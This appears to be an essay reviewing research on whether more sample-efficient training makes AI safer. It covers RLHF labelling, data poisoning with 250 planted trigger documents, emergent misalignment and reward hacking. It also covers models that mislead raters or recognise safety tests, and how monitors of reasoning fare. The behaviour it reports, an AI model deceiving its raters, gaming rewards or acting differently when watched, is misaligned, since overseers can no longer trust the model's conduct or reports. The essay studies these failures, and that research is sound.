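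The second plan produces a model of the same ability as the old method does, so the model is cheaper but no safer. The third and fourth plans use as much human time as the old method. Under the third, a rater has ten minutes for each judgement and could run a piece of code or look up the sources of a medical answer, which would be impossible in one minute. The fourth produces a model that raters like better but have not examined any more closely.

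A developer could also have nine people spend a minute each on every comparison and take the majority view, which would take 3,000 hours in total. If each person is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if all nine fall for the same confident mistake, adding raters doesn't help, and giving one person more time or asking an expert is better.

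Careful labels also help more if the agent learns the right lesson from them. Even a model that has learned what raters want during training may not apply it in new situations.

### Repairing a bad reward

Trainers can write a roughly correct reward and use human judgements to fix its mistakes, instead of teaching the whole goal through judgements. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this on four simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, an agent controlled a group of self-driving cars near a motorway and earned reward for the average speed of all vehicles. It learned to block the on-ramp so that other cars couldn't join and slow the motorway traffic. The other tasks were setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and watering tomatoes in a small grid.

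Their method adds a learned correction to the original reward. In each round, raters compare runs by the current agent with runs by a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. When the rater prefers the run with the higher original reward, the method is designed to leave the reward unchanged. When the rater prefers the other run, the method tends to lower the score of the worse run, as judged by the rater, instead of raising the score of the better one. This suits rewards that overrate some bad behaviour, such as blocking the on-ramp.

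In an ideal case, one judgement is enough. Suppose an agent has 1,000 options. Option 1,000 is the best, but the flawed reward ranks it second, behind option 1. The reference policy always takes option 2, which is better than option 1.

The agent takes option 1, the rater prefers option 2, and the correction moves option 1 below option 2. Option 1,000 now has the highest score, so the agent takes it. If the rater compared random pairs instead, option 1 would first come up after 500 comparisons on average. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed this example to suit their method. They also describe a case in which the agent settles on an option that beats the reference but isn't the best available.

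Each round on the simulated tasks used between 361 and 6,241 comparisons, depending on the task. The 361 came from comparing each of 19 runs by the agent with each of 19 by the reference policy, so a person could settle them all by ranking those 38 runs. After two rounds, the method did better than every alternative given the same number of comparisons on three of the tasks, and tied for best on traffic. One alternative was learning a reward entirely from comparisons.

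Learning from scratch could fail in surprising ways even with plenty of labels. In the tomato task, the goal was to water every tomato once. After 1,800 comparisons, a version of the 2017 method instead rewarded the agent whenever it entered a square with a tomato, so the agent stayed in one square and kept collecting reward. In many of the comparisons, the better run had visited more tomatoes. That pattern fitted the wrong rule as well as the right one, so more comparisons like these might not have helped.

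The evidence for repair comes from simulated raters who knew the true reward. On the tomato task, results got worse when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubled the noise in the labels, which would cut raters' accuracy on a given pair from 90% to 75%, for example. The method also failed on that task when it started from a random reward, since it depends on the designer getting much of the goal right at the start. On the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so repair doesn't remove the danger of over-optimisation.

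### Raters who make mistakes

Extra time helps only if raters can use it to find what is wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) separates mistakes that better procedures could reduce from those that RLHF can't fully fix. Raters get tired or bored, and people who earn a fixed amount per label have a reason to hurry. Some pass the work to a chatbot. A developer who needs fewer labels can afford to pay for more careful ones, so label efficiency should help with these problems.

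More time per judgement helps less when the work itself is hard to judge. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. In another case, trainers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. It learned instead to move between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the raters. They might not have noticed even if they had watched the clip for longer, but a second camera angle would have immediately shown that the hand wasn't holding the object.

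RLHF can also reward a model for misleading its raters. Casper and colleagues note that models trained this way can sound confident when they are wrong, and that sounding confident can earn them better ratings. A more efficient learner could pick up this habit from fewer bad labels. It would also be easier to sabotage, because a malicious rater who supplies 200 labels contributes 0.1% of a set of 200,000 but 1% of a set of 20,000. The smaller set is easier to check for sabotage, but that only helps if the developer checks it.

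Choosing the most informative comparisons might lead people to make more mistakes, because they may also find it hard to compare two answers that 100 networks disagree about. Casper and colleagues warn that measures of a network's confidence can be unreliable. In the 2017 experiments, choosing clips on which the reward models disagreed led to worse results on some tasks than choosing clips at random.

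Asghari and colleagues expect answers to become too complex for people to compare unaided, and suggest that AI could help. Instead of comparing two long answers, a rater might check an AI system's reason for preferring one. If training needed a tenth as many labels, the rater would have ten minutes to check a claim that a line of code contains a security flaw. This seems most useful when a problem is easy to confirm once someone points it out. If the AI system leaves out the worst flaw, the rater may still miss it.

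### Are there too few labels?

Label efficiency matters less if developers already have enough labels. Christiano and colleagues thought they were close to that point in 2017. Their Atari training runs used about $25 of computation, and 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage. A tenfold reduction in comparisons would have cut the total from $61 to about $29, and a further tenfold reduction would have saved only $3 more.

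In a 2024 study, Hou and colleagues found that even large increases in preference data improved language models very little with existing RLHF methods. This fits Aouad and colleagues' finding that extra comparisons help less and less.

Asghari and colleagues argue that developers saw little benefit from more labels because of the methods they used. In offline RLHF, the original model writes all the answers, so later labels mostly compare more answers of the same kind. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm keeps producing new answers as the model improves, and it got much more benefit from the same number of labels.

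Label efficiency seems most valuable where labels are expensive, as when a surgeon has to judge the work. An AI system's mistakes could also do the most damage in these areas, and an untrained rater would be least likely to notice them.

### Safer models or better products?

Even accurate labels may improve a product more than its safety. Asghari and colleagues illustrate their progress with a mathematics problem that their model gets right and the model trained with offline RLHF gets wrong, which is a gain in ability. With the same number of labels, a more efficient method would produce a more capable model, and companies have a commercial reason to want one.

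Researchers were debating this well before the latest gains. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. In his view, the simplest plausible ways to make AI safe involve people judging what a system does and training it to act in ways they rate highly. He expects simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it can cause harm too quickly for anyone to respond. He also rejects the idea that any progress in RLHF automatically improves safety.

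Critics reply that RLHF mainly helped companies build more popular products. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic credits RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and guesses that ChatGPT sped up AI as much as about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The comment responds to a claim that RLHF mattered little to companies' income because imitating good examples worked nearly as well.

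The $10 billion is a guess, and RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT's success is hard to estimate because ChatGPT was also free, had a simple chat interface and used a newer underlying model than GPT-3. But the critic has a point that even a modest improvement can matter a lot commercially if it makes a model pleasant enough for ordinary people to use.

Another argument from the same discussion is that others would have developed RLHF anyway. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialised in RL and would probably have found this method or something equally good. If so, the early research did less harm than critics think, but also less good. If it brought RLHF forward by a year, companies got a better product a year sooner and safety researchers got an extra year to study RLHF's failures. Whether this was worthwhile depends on what the researchers learned in that year that they could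 not have learned from weaker methods.

Companies will probably keep looking for ways to need fewer human labels, because labels cost money and better answers attract customers. They have less reason to spend the labelling hours they save on problems that customers rarely notice, such as a hidden security flaw in code that otherwise works.

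## Would learning from less data keep harmful patterns out?

Suppose a company trains a coding agent on a million examples of code, too many for people to read, and some contain hidden security flaws that the agent could learn to copy. If a more efficient learner needed only 100,000 examples, the company could leave out the sources it trusts least and check the rest. The smaller set would also contain fewer flaws. But a more efficient learner learns more from each example, so it could learn to copy a flaw after seeing it fewer times.

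### Fewer samples that each count for more

As an illustration, write

harmful influence = N × c × w

where N is the number of samples, c is the share of them that are harmful, and w is how strongly each one affects the learner. The formula is a simplification, because the effects of real samples don't just add up.

If 0.1% of a million samples are harmful, the learner trains on 1,000 harmful ones. A learner ten times as efficient needs only 100,000 samples, of which 100 are harmful. But if it is more efficient because every sample affects it ten times as much, those 100 samples have as much harmful influence as the original 1,000.

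| Learner | N | c | w | Harmful influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient, no checking | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Efficient, no checking | 100,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Efficient, staff remove nine in ten harmful samples | 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 100 |
| Efficient, equal budget of samples, no checking | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 10,000 |

The first three rows compare learners of equal ability. If efficiency raises the influence of every sample equally, N × w is the same for both learners, and the efficient one is safer only if a smaller share of its samples is harmful. At one minute per sample, checking the million samples takes 16,667 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, while checking 100,000 takes 1,667 hours, or about ten months.

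In the same 1,667 hours, staff could check only a tenth of the inefficient learner's samples. If they caught nine in ten of the harmful samples they checked, they would remove 90 and leave 910. The efficient learner is therefore safer only if the company does the checking instead of saving the money. In the last row, the company trains the efficient learner on all million samples, so the harmful and useful samples both have ten times as much influence.

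### Removing dangerous knowledge

Pre-training text contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to check. Reading 100 million of them at a minute each would take 1.7 million hours, so developers have to filter the text automatically. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep the models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon.

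The strictest filter dropped any document that contained two or more words from a list of technical terms. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9% in the final stage. A milder version had a small language model recheck the suspect documents in the final stage, and dropped only about 5%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a test of this knowledge that scored each possible answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options. Their performance in other subjects did not appear to suffer. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, they still had much less of this knowledge than an unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, had failed after less than a tenth as much further training.

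But when O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, the models used it well. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights but left the models able to understand them, so an agent with a search tool could look up and use facts it had never learned.

Better sample efficiency would help a developer who wants to filter training data more strictly, because a model that needs less text can still learn well after more of it is removed. Strict filters also remove harmless biology text, and O'Brien and colleagues had to repeat some of the remaining text to keep training equally long.

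The same efficiency could later weaken the protection. It withstood 300 million tokens of further training partly because today's models learn unfamiliar facts slowly. A learner ten times as efficient might pick up the missing knowledge from 30 million. O'Brien and colleagues expect that finding good data would be the hardest part of restoring that knowledge, since the collection of documents and test questions they drew on cost over $200,000 to make. That obstacle would be much smaller for a learner that needed a tenth as much data.

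### Choosing text about how AI behaves

Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text from pre-training has sometimes left models easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works better on precise facts, which appear in few documents, than on general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without special knowledge.

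Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied a tendency that matters more for safety. Pre-training text contains many stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down, and a model might learn from them that AI systems behave this way. The researchers pre-trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, changing only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added invented documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems behaved well or badly. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned option in thousands of scenarios, only some of which matched the topics of the added documents.

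| Pre-training text | Misaligned choices, matching topics | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing text did, even when they were added late in training. Tice and colleagues put 500 million tokens of good examples into the last 1% of pre-training, and 15.2% of the model's choices were misaligned after it had also learned to follow instructions. The figure was 13.2% when they spread about ten times as many tokens through all of pre-training. If an efficient learner gets more from every sample, developers may also need fewer good examples, which they can write themselves.

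It is also hard to say which samples are harmful. After the models were trained to follow instructions, the one trained on extra stories of misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Early exposure to examples of bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to discourage that behaviour. A developer who deletes everything unpleasant could therefore reduce the counted value of c without making the model any safer.

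The test is simple, and a model's choice between two written options doesn't show how it would act as an agent. But such a small share of the text had a large effect, which is good evidence that developers can shape behaviour by selecting data.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Bad training examples can also affect a model's behaviour on other subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about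 cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model a harmful pattern. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples (295) had roughly the same effect as training on all of them, while training on a random 1% (59) had little effect.

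This result weakens the argument that smaller datasets are safer in themselves. Under the formula, cutting harmful samples from 5,900 to 295 reduces harmful influence twentyfold, but here it did not reduce the harm. The harm does fall away below some number of harmful samples, but that number depends on how often the learner sees each one. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the most influential 1% of samples until the model had made as many updates as in full training, most of the misalignment came back. A learner that needs fewer samples because it reuses them could likewise become misaligned from a handful of harmful ones.

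Checking is also harder than the formula suggests, because w varies between samples. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest estimated influence lowered the share of misaligned answers from 45% to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. Removing the 20% that a standard safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference, so the samples that look worst to a reviewer may not do the most damage. The most influential samples also differed from one model to another.

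### Why a few examples go so far

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o and found patterns of activity that correspond to kinds of character. One of these, a "toxic persona", is most active on the speech of morally dubious people. Training on wrong advice strengthened this pattern. Strengthening it artificially made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of such patterns in four open models and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

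On this account, the 6,000 examples make a model draw on malicious characters it already knows, rather than teaching it to be malicious, much as training on one mathematics problem can bring out mathematics a model has already learned. This would explain why each example has so much influence. Tice and colleagues found that their changes to pre-training text did not prevent emergent misalignment, so removing villains from that text may not solve the problem.

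Good examples can be just as powerful as bad ones. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to almost completely reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. This repair needs little data, but someone has to notice the problem first, and Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to undo.

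Results differ on how large a share of bad data a model can tolerate. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and found mild misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. According to *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), 10% incorrect data was enough to make GPT-4o much less accurate and less safe. Standard tests may miss some of the damage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. When prompts resembled the coding examples, models trained on a larger share of insecure code were more misaligned.

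The most reassuring results come from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, in which Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two became misaligned in both training runs. Misalignment began late, after models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task, so stopping earlier would have avoided most of the harm. As with flawed rewards, the danger for an efficient learner comes from training it for as long as before. In tests with medical data, however, the bad effects were harder to separate from learning the task.

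### 250 documents

A model can learn some harmful behaviour from a tiny share of bad data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied documents that an attacker plants in the training text to create a hidden behaviour. In their main experiment, the model wrote gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared and otherwise behaved normally. They pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to create the behaviour, but 100 were not.

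The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. Halving or doubling the clean text for the smaller models made little difference either. When Souly and colleagues gave an existing model further training, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also barely affected how many bad ones it took to plant a behaviour.

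The number of harmful samples, N × c, therefore mattered far more than their share of the data. Clean text probably gives little protection because it almost never contains the attacker's phrase, so nothing in it contradicts the hidden behaviour. Emergent misalignment usually needs a much larger share of bad data, perhaps because good advice counteracts bad advice.

An efficient learner trained on a random tenth of the same text would see about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents. The attack would fail if the learner still needed more than 100 of them, but could succeed if it also learned the hidden behaviour from a tenth as many. Souly and colleagues didn't vary the learning algorithm, so their results don't show which would happen. An attacker could also plant ten times as many documents.

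Even imperfect checking would help in either case. A filter that caught 60% of the 250 documents would leave 100, which was too few. Recognising them among billions of tokens is hard, but it gets easier as the dataset shrinks.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching behaviour. They did not test whether any behaviour planted in pre-training would survive realistic safety training.

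### Do larger models learn harm from fewer examples?

Larger language models generally need fewer examples to learn something, so comparing models of different sizes gives some idea of how w changes as efficiency improves. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) trained 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. After the same amount of training, larger models had usually learned more of the harmful behaviour. The trend was clear for answering dangerous requests and for political bias, but uncertain for hidden flaws in code. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend.

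Other studies mostly agree that larger models are easier to harm. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that 100 bad samples caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million, though in another of its experiments the largest model was the hardest to harm. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment, with a correlation of 0.67. After training on insecure code, only models above 200 billion parameters showed it consistently. Paulo and colleagues used smaller models, which became misaligned after training on bad advice, so the type of data matters as well as model size.

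This evidence suggests that an efficient learner won't learn faster from useful samples while ignoring harmful ones. But model size is an imperfect substitute for sample efficiency, because larger models also know more and, as Bowen and colleagues point out, their safety training may be easier to undo. They suggest comparing how quickly models of different sizes learn harmful and harmless behaviour. If larger models learned both faster by the same factor, w would rise equally for all samples, as in the table. If the factor were greater for harmful behaviour, efficiency would make training more dangerous even at equal ability.

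### Data that the learner makes itself

Nearly all of these experiments trained models on text that existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the learner produces much of its own data by acting. A company can still screen some of what goes into RL beforehand:

- the demonstrations it uses to teach the agent before RL starts
- the tasks and the automatic checks that score them
- the human comparisons that train a reward model.

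The comparisons need screening because an attacker can plant bad ones, as Rando and Tramèr did in a 2023 study of RLHF that Souly and colleagues cite.

Nobody can screen the agent's attempts in advance, because the current policy generates them during training. The harmful share can also change as training goes on. If 0.1% of a fixed set of 100,000 examples are harmful, the set contains 100 harmful examples. If an agent makes 100,000 attempts, and the share that cheat successfully rises steadily from 0.1% to 20% because cheating earns reward, about 10,000 of them are harmful. Cleaning the demonstrations might delay this but wouldn't prevent it if the scoring still rewarded cheating.

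Unlike imitation learning, which trains a model to copy every example, RL makes an attempt less likely if it scores badly. A harmful attempt with a low score can therefore teach the agent what to avoid, and deleting it could make training less safe. In RL, c should count only the harmful attempts that earn a high reward, so checking the scoring is usually more useful than removing attempts.

People can still read an agent's attempts before it learns from them, and an efficient agent needs fewer attempts. But training has to wait for the reviewers, and an attempt of a million tokens takes a long time to read. Agents that store and reuse their experience have an advantage, because staff can remove a bad attempt from the store before training repeats it many times.

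There is little direct evidence about RL, but in one study Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with an automatic grader that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice, and the model became misaligned more broadly. A single score for each answer was enough to cause this, even though a score carries far less information than a written example. The effect was substantially stronger in a version of the model that had no safety training. When GPT-4o learned from written examples instead, earlier safety training made no meaningful difference.

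One explanation is that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own attempts. If so, choosing earlier training data carefully could make RL safer indirectly, because the agent would try fewer harmful things. Tice and colleagues didn't test whether the benefits of their pre-training text persist after RL with verifiable rewards.

An agent may also learn what its developers filtered out of the pre-training text. If it can search the web during training, it can find the missing biology and use it to complete a task, as the filtered models did with an abstract. RL could then reinforce the successful attempt and store some of that knowledge in the weights. A more sample-efficient agent would need fewer such attempts, so developers would also have to filter what it reads during RL.

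## Is a system safer if it needed less reinforcement learning?

An agent trained with RL learns from its own attempts, and some attempts succeed through methods its developers would not want. Of two equally able agents, the one that needed less RL had fewer chances to learn such methods, so it might be safer. The comparison is difficult, though, because an agent can go through far fewer episodes and still change just as much.

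### Rewarding whatever works

If a sales agent closes a deal by misleading a customer, RL reinforces the deception just as it would reinforce honesty in an honest sale. Some people who work on AI safety therefore suggest reaching a given level of ability with as little RL as possible, for example by training a model to imitate people who do the job honestly.

Imitation gives less protection than this suggests. A developer could train one model with RL and then train a second to copy it, and the second would learn the first model's bad behaviours without any RL. A developer could also design rewards so that RL makes the same updates as imitation. Whether a developer used RL therefore matters less than which behaviours the training could have produced.

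### How freely can training search?

On one view, the risk depends on how much room training leaves for solutions that nobody intended. Suppose a simulated two-legged robot has to climb a mountain 15 kilometres to the east. A sparse reward gives it nothing until it reaches the top, while a dense reward scores every step, down to the position of its toes. The dense reward is much easier to learn from and leaves the robot little choice but to walk. Under the sparse reward, any way of getting to the top counts, including exploiting a fault in the physics simulation that launches the robot across the map.

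But a robot that starts with random movements would almost never reach the top, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. A computer with unlimited computing power could try every policy and keep the best one, which might be very strange. Practical RL needs guidance, such as frequent rewards, the rules of a game or what a model learned in pre-training. This guidance also makes the outcome easier to predict, so on this view practical RL is not dangerous enough to avoid altogether.

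Critics reply that a search can have enough guidance to succeed and still surprise its designers. Nobody could have predicted MuZero's chess strategies from its code, or nuclear weapons from the structure of the human brain. Defenders accept this but point out that people can know the limits of a search without knowing what it will find. MuZero may discover a strange opening, but it won't learn to deceive its programmers. This argument is convincing for chess, but much less so for an agent that can write code, search the web and read about its own training.

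Experiments give stronger evidence that dense rewards speed up learning than that they restrict what an agent learns. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. Without credit for turning the right way, it learned more slowly but eventually performed just as well. *SA-VLA* (2026) gives some evidence that dense rewards restrict what an agent learns. In its robot-control experiments, dense rewards made training faster and steadier and helped keep robots from adopting accidental behaviours.

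The type of dense reward matters too. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) trained a network to tell a robot's successful attempts from its failures, then rewarded the robot for reaching situations typical of success. The robot learned significantly faster, and they proved that the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best. So if the best policy under the sparse reward exploits a fault in the simulation, it is still the best policy after the extra reward is added. A reward for good footwork could rule out that exploit, but only because a designer has decided in advance that the robot should walk.

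Dense rewards also did little to prevent reward hacking in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). Models wrote code and were rewarded either only for passing every test or partially for each test passed. With partial rewards, hacking took hold slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant, and hacking ended up about as common. The delay was probably because partial rewards raised the average score, so the first hacks beat the average by less.

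### Avoiding RL may take a smarter model

A developer who avoids RL has to make the system useful in some other way, probably by starting from a much more capable model. Suppose a small model becomes a good software agent after RL, and only a far larger one can do the job as well without RL. The larger model would also understand more about other subjects, including people and perhaps its own oversight. If most of the danger comes from how smart a model is, avoiding RL could make the system more dangerous. Someone could also later train the larger model with RL, producing a far more capable agent than the small one.

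RL also teaches some things that any useful agent needs, however it learns them, such as how to carry out long tasks and some knowledge of its own abilities. It may therefore be better to cut particular kinds of RL than to cut RL in general. Training that leads to strategies people can't understand seems especially risky, as does training on results that the agent often gets by cheating. RL in which a person reads and judges the whole attempt seems less worrying, but it takes a lot of skilled labour, so developers may do too little of it and build larger models instead.

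Better sample efficiency has this drawback when it comes from starting with a larger model that already knows more, but not when a better algorithm lets the same small model learn the same job from fewer attempts.

### Fewer episodes, but how much less change?

Training pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes a policy away from where it started, need not fall with the number of episodes. KL divergence, the measure of movement used in the experiments on flawed reward models, makes this easy to see. If the starting policy succeeds at a task with probability p, and the trained policy always succeeds, then

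KL ≥ ln(1/p)

To succeed every time, a policy that starts with a 1% success rate has to move at least 4.6 units, whether training takes 10,000 episodes or 1,000. It moves only this minimum distance if it drops every failing answer and keeps the successful ones in their original proportions.

| Learner | Starting success rate | Episodes | Smallest possible KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient | 1% | 10,000 | 4.6 |
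| Efficient because of a better algorithm | 1% | 1,000 | 4.6 |
| Efficient because of better prior knowledge | 50% | 1,000 | 0.7 |

If a better algorithm learns the same policy in a tenth of the episodes, each episode has to change the policy about ten times as much on average. Only prior knowledge reduces the total change that RL has to make, because pre-training has already made part of it, and any bad habits from pre-training are still there.

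Better exploration can have the opposite effect. Suppose it leads the learner to a solution that the starting policy would produce once in a million attempts. If the learner adopts that solution every time, its KL divergence from the starting policy is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, three times the minimum for the same success rate. The learner may have trained on very few episodes and still behave in a way nobody expected.

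### Reinforcement learning against imitation

In practice, training can move a policy much further than the minimum, and imitation often does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry and software tool use, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. The RL runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty on KL divergence. At equal skill on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the fine-tuned models lost a substantial part of theirs.

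Suppose a model solves a problem by method X 6% of the time and by method Y 2% of the time, and otherwise fails. The closest policy that always succeeds uses X 75% of the time and Y 25%, at a KL divergence from the original model of ln(1/0.08), or about 2.5. Fine-tuning the model on examples that all use Y would make it succeed just as often, but at a divergence of ln(1/0.02), or about 3.9. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a common form of RL ends at the closest successful policy. They call this tendency RL's razor.

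They also tested two possible reasons for the difference. RL trains on the model's own answers, and it usually learns from failures as well as successes. A version of RL that ignored failures preserved old abilities about as well as ordinary RL, while a method that learned from another model's failures did about as badly as fine-tuning. A model therefore seems to stay close to its starting point because it learns from its own current answers.

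In a small experiment with images of digits, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the networks forgot, and in the language models it explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged this divergence over the starting policy's answers, the reverse of the definition used earlier. No measure of change in the digit network's weights explained more than 58%. Fine-tuning could even cause less forgetting than RL when its labels were the correct ones closest to what the network already tended to answer. Imitation therefore does not always change a model more than RL does, but it does when the examples are far from the model's own behaviour.

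These results weaken the case for replacing RL with imitation, but they don't show that a policy close to its starting point is safe. If Y in the example is a way to cheat, the nearest successful policy still cheats a quarter of the time. The tests of forgetting covered abilities such as general knowledge and programming, so they don't show whether a model would keep its earlier safety training.

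The results also don't show what happens with more sample-efficient RL. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study RL that learns from attempts by earlier versions of the policy, which is how programs such as BBF save samples. If staying close to the starting point depends on new answers from the current policy, heavy replay of old attempts might lose some of the benefit. An efficient learner could then move further from its starting point than an inefficient one to reach the same skill.

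### Noticing the test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only during the test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of the RL that taught o3 its skills, before any safety training. During that training, the share of attempts at misalignment tests in which the model reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training contained no tests of this kind.

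The model also reasoned more about graders and oversight in general, both on these tests and on hard engineering tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in a test of whether the model would falsify records, such thoughts became steadily more common while its reasoning stayed about the same length. When asked afterwards, the model was not significantly better at telling tests from real use, so RL may have made it more inclined to think about tests without making it better at spotting them. In many of the tests for misaligned behaviour, the rate of such behaviour rose or stayed about as high as before.

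This is evidence that more RL can make a model think more about how people judge it, but the later versions were also more capable. Comparing equally capable models would require a second algorithm that taught the same skills in fewer episodes. As with reward hacking, using fewer episodes would help only if the habit depends on how often training rewards it.

Olmo 3 is an open family of models whose developers released versions from each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that activity inside the models already differed between test questions and ordinary conversations after pre-training. Fine-tuning made the difference clearer, and later stages changed it little. In the version with 32 billion parameters, the share of written answers with some sign of evaluation awareness rose from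 0.9% to 3.4% with fine-tuning, and reached 6.1% after the final reasoning stage. In the 7-billion version, it rose from 0.5% to 3.7% and then fell slightly to 3.2%.

Extra RL also seems to have made the model mention being tested more often. Olmo 3.1 had the same earlier training as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 but about three more weeks of RL, and its answers on safety tests were roughly twice as likely to mention being tested. Models can also pick up this habit by imitation. Olmo 3 learned to copy answers written by another model, and in a sample of safety questions, about 21% of those answers mentioned a possible test.

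Counting how often a model mentions being tested can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Spontaneous mentions of being in a test fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6, but the share of tests the model identified when asked rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. A model that needed less RL may therefore still recognise tests even if it rarely mentions them.

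### Does longer training make reasoning harder to read?

RL can teach a model to work through problems in writing, which people or another AI system can check for signs of bad behaviour. A larger model without RL might do more of its reasoning inside its network, which is much harder to inspect. Written reasoning helps with oversight only if it reveals what led to the answer.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked this in two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, over 800 steps of RL with verifiable rewards. For most of their tests, they planted hints in questions and had another model, the monitor, read the reasoning for signs that a hint had influenced the answer. They then calculated

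score = (share of influenced answers the monitor caught) × (share of other answers it correctly cleared)

A monitor that catches 80% of influenced answers and correctly clears 70% of the others scores 0.56. The table shows the average gains in this score on science, programming and general knowledge. The later gains are measured from the best score in the first 300 steps.

| Training problems | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
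|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Reasoning became more informative early in training, and further training usually added little. Reasoning later became less informative only in mathematics, and the decline was small, so the results don't support a general claim that more RL makes reasoning harder to monitor. The choice of problems mattered at least as much as the length of training. More capable models didn't always have more informative reasoning.

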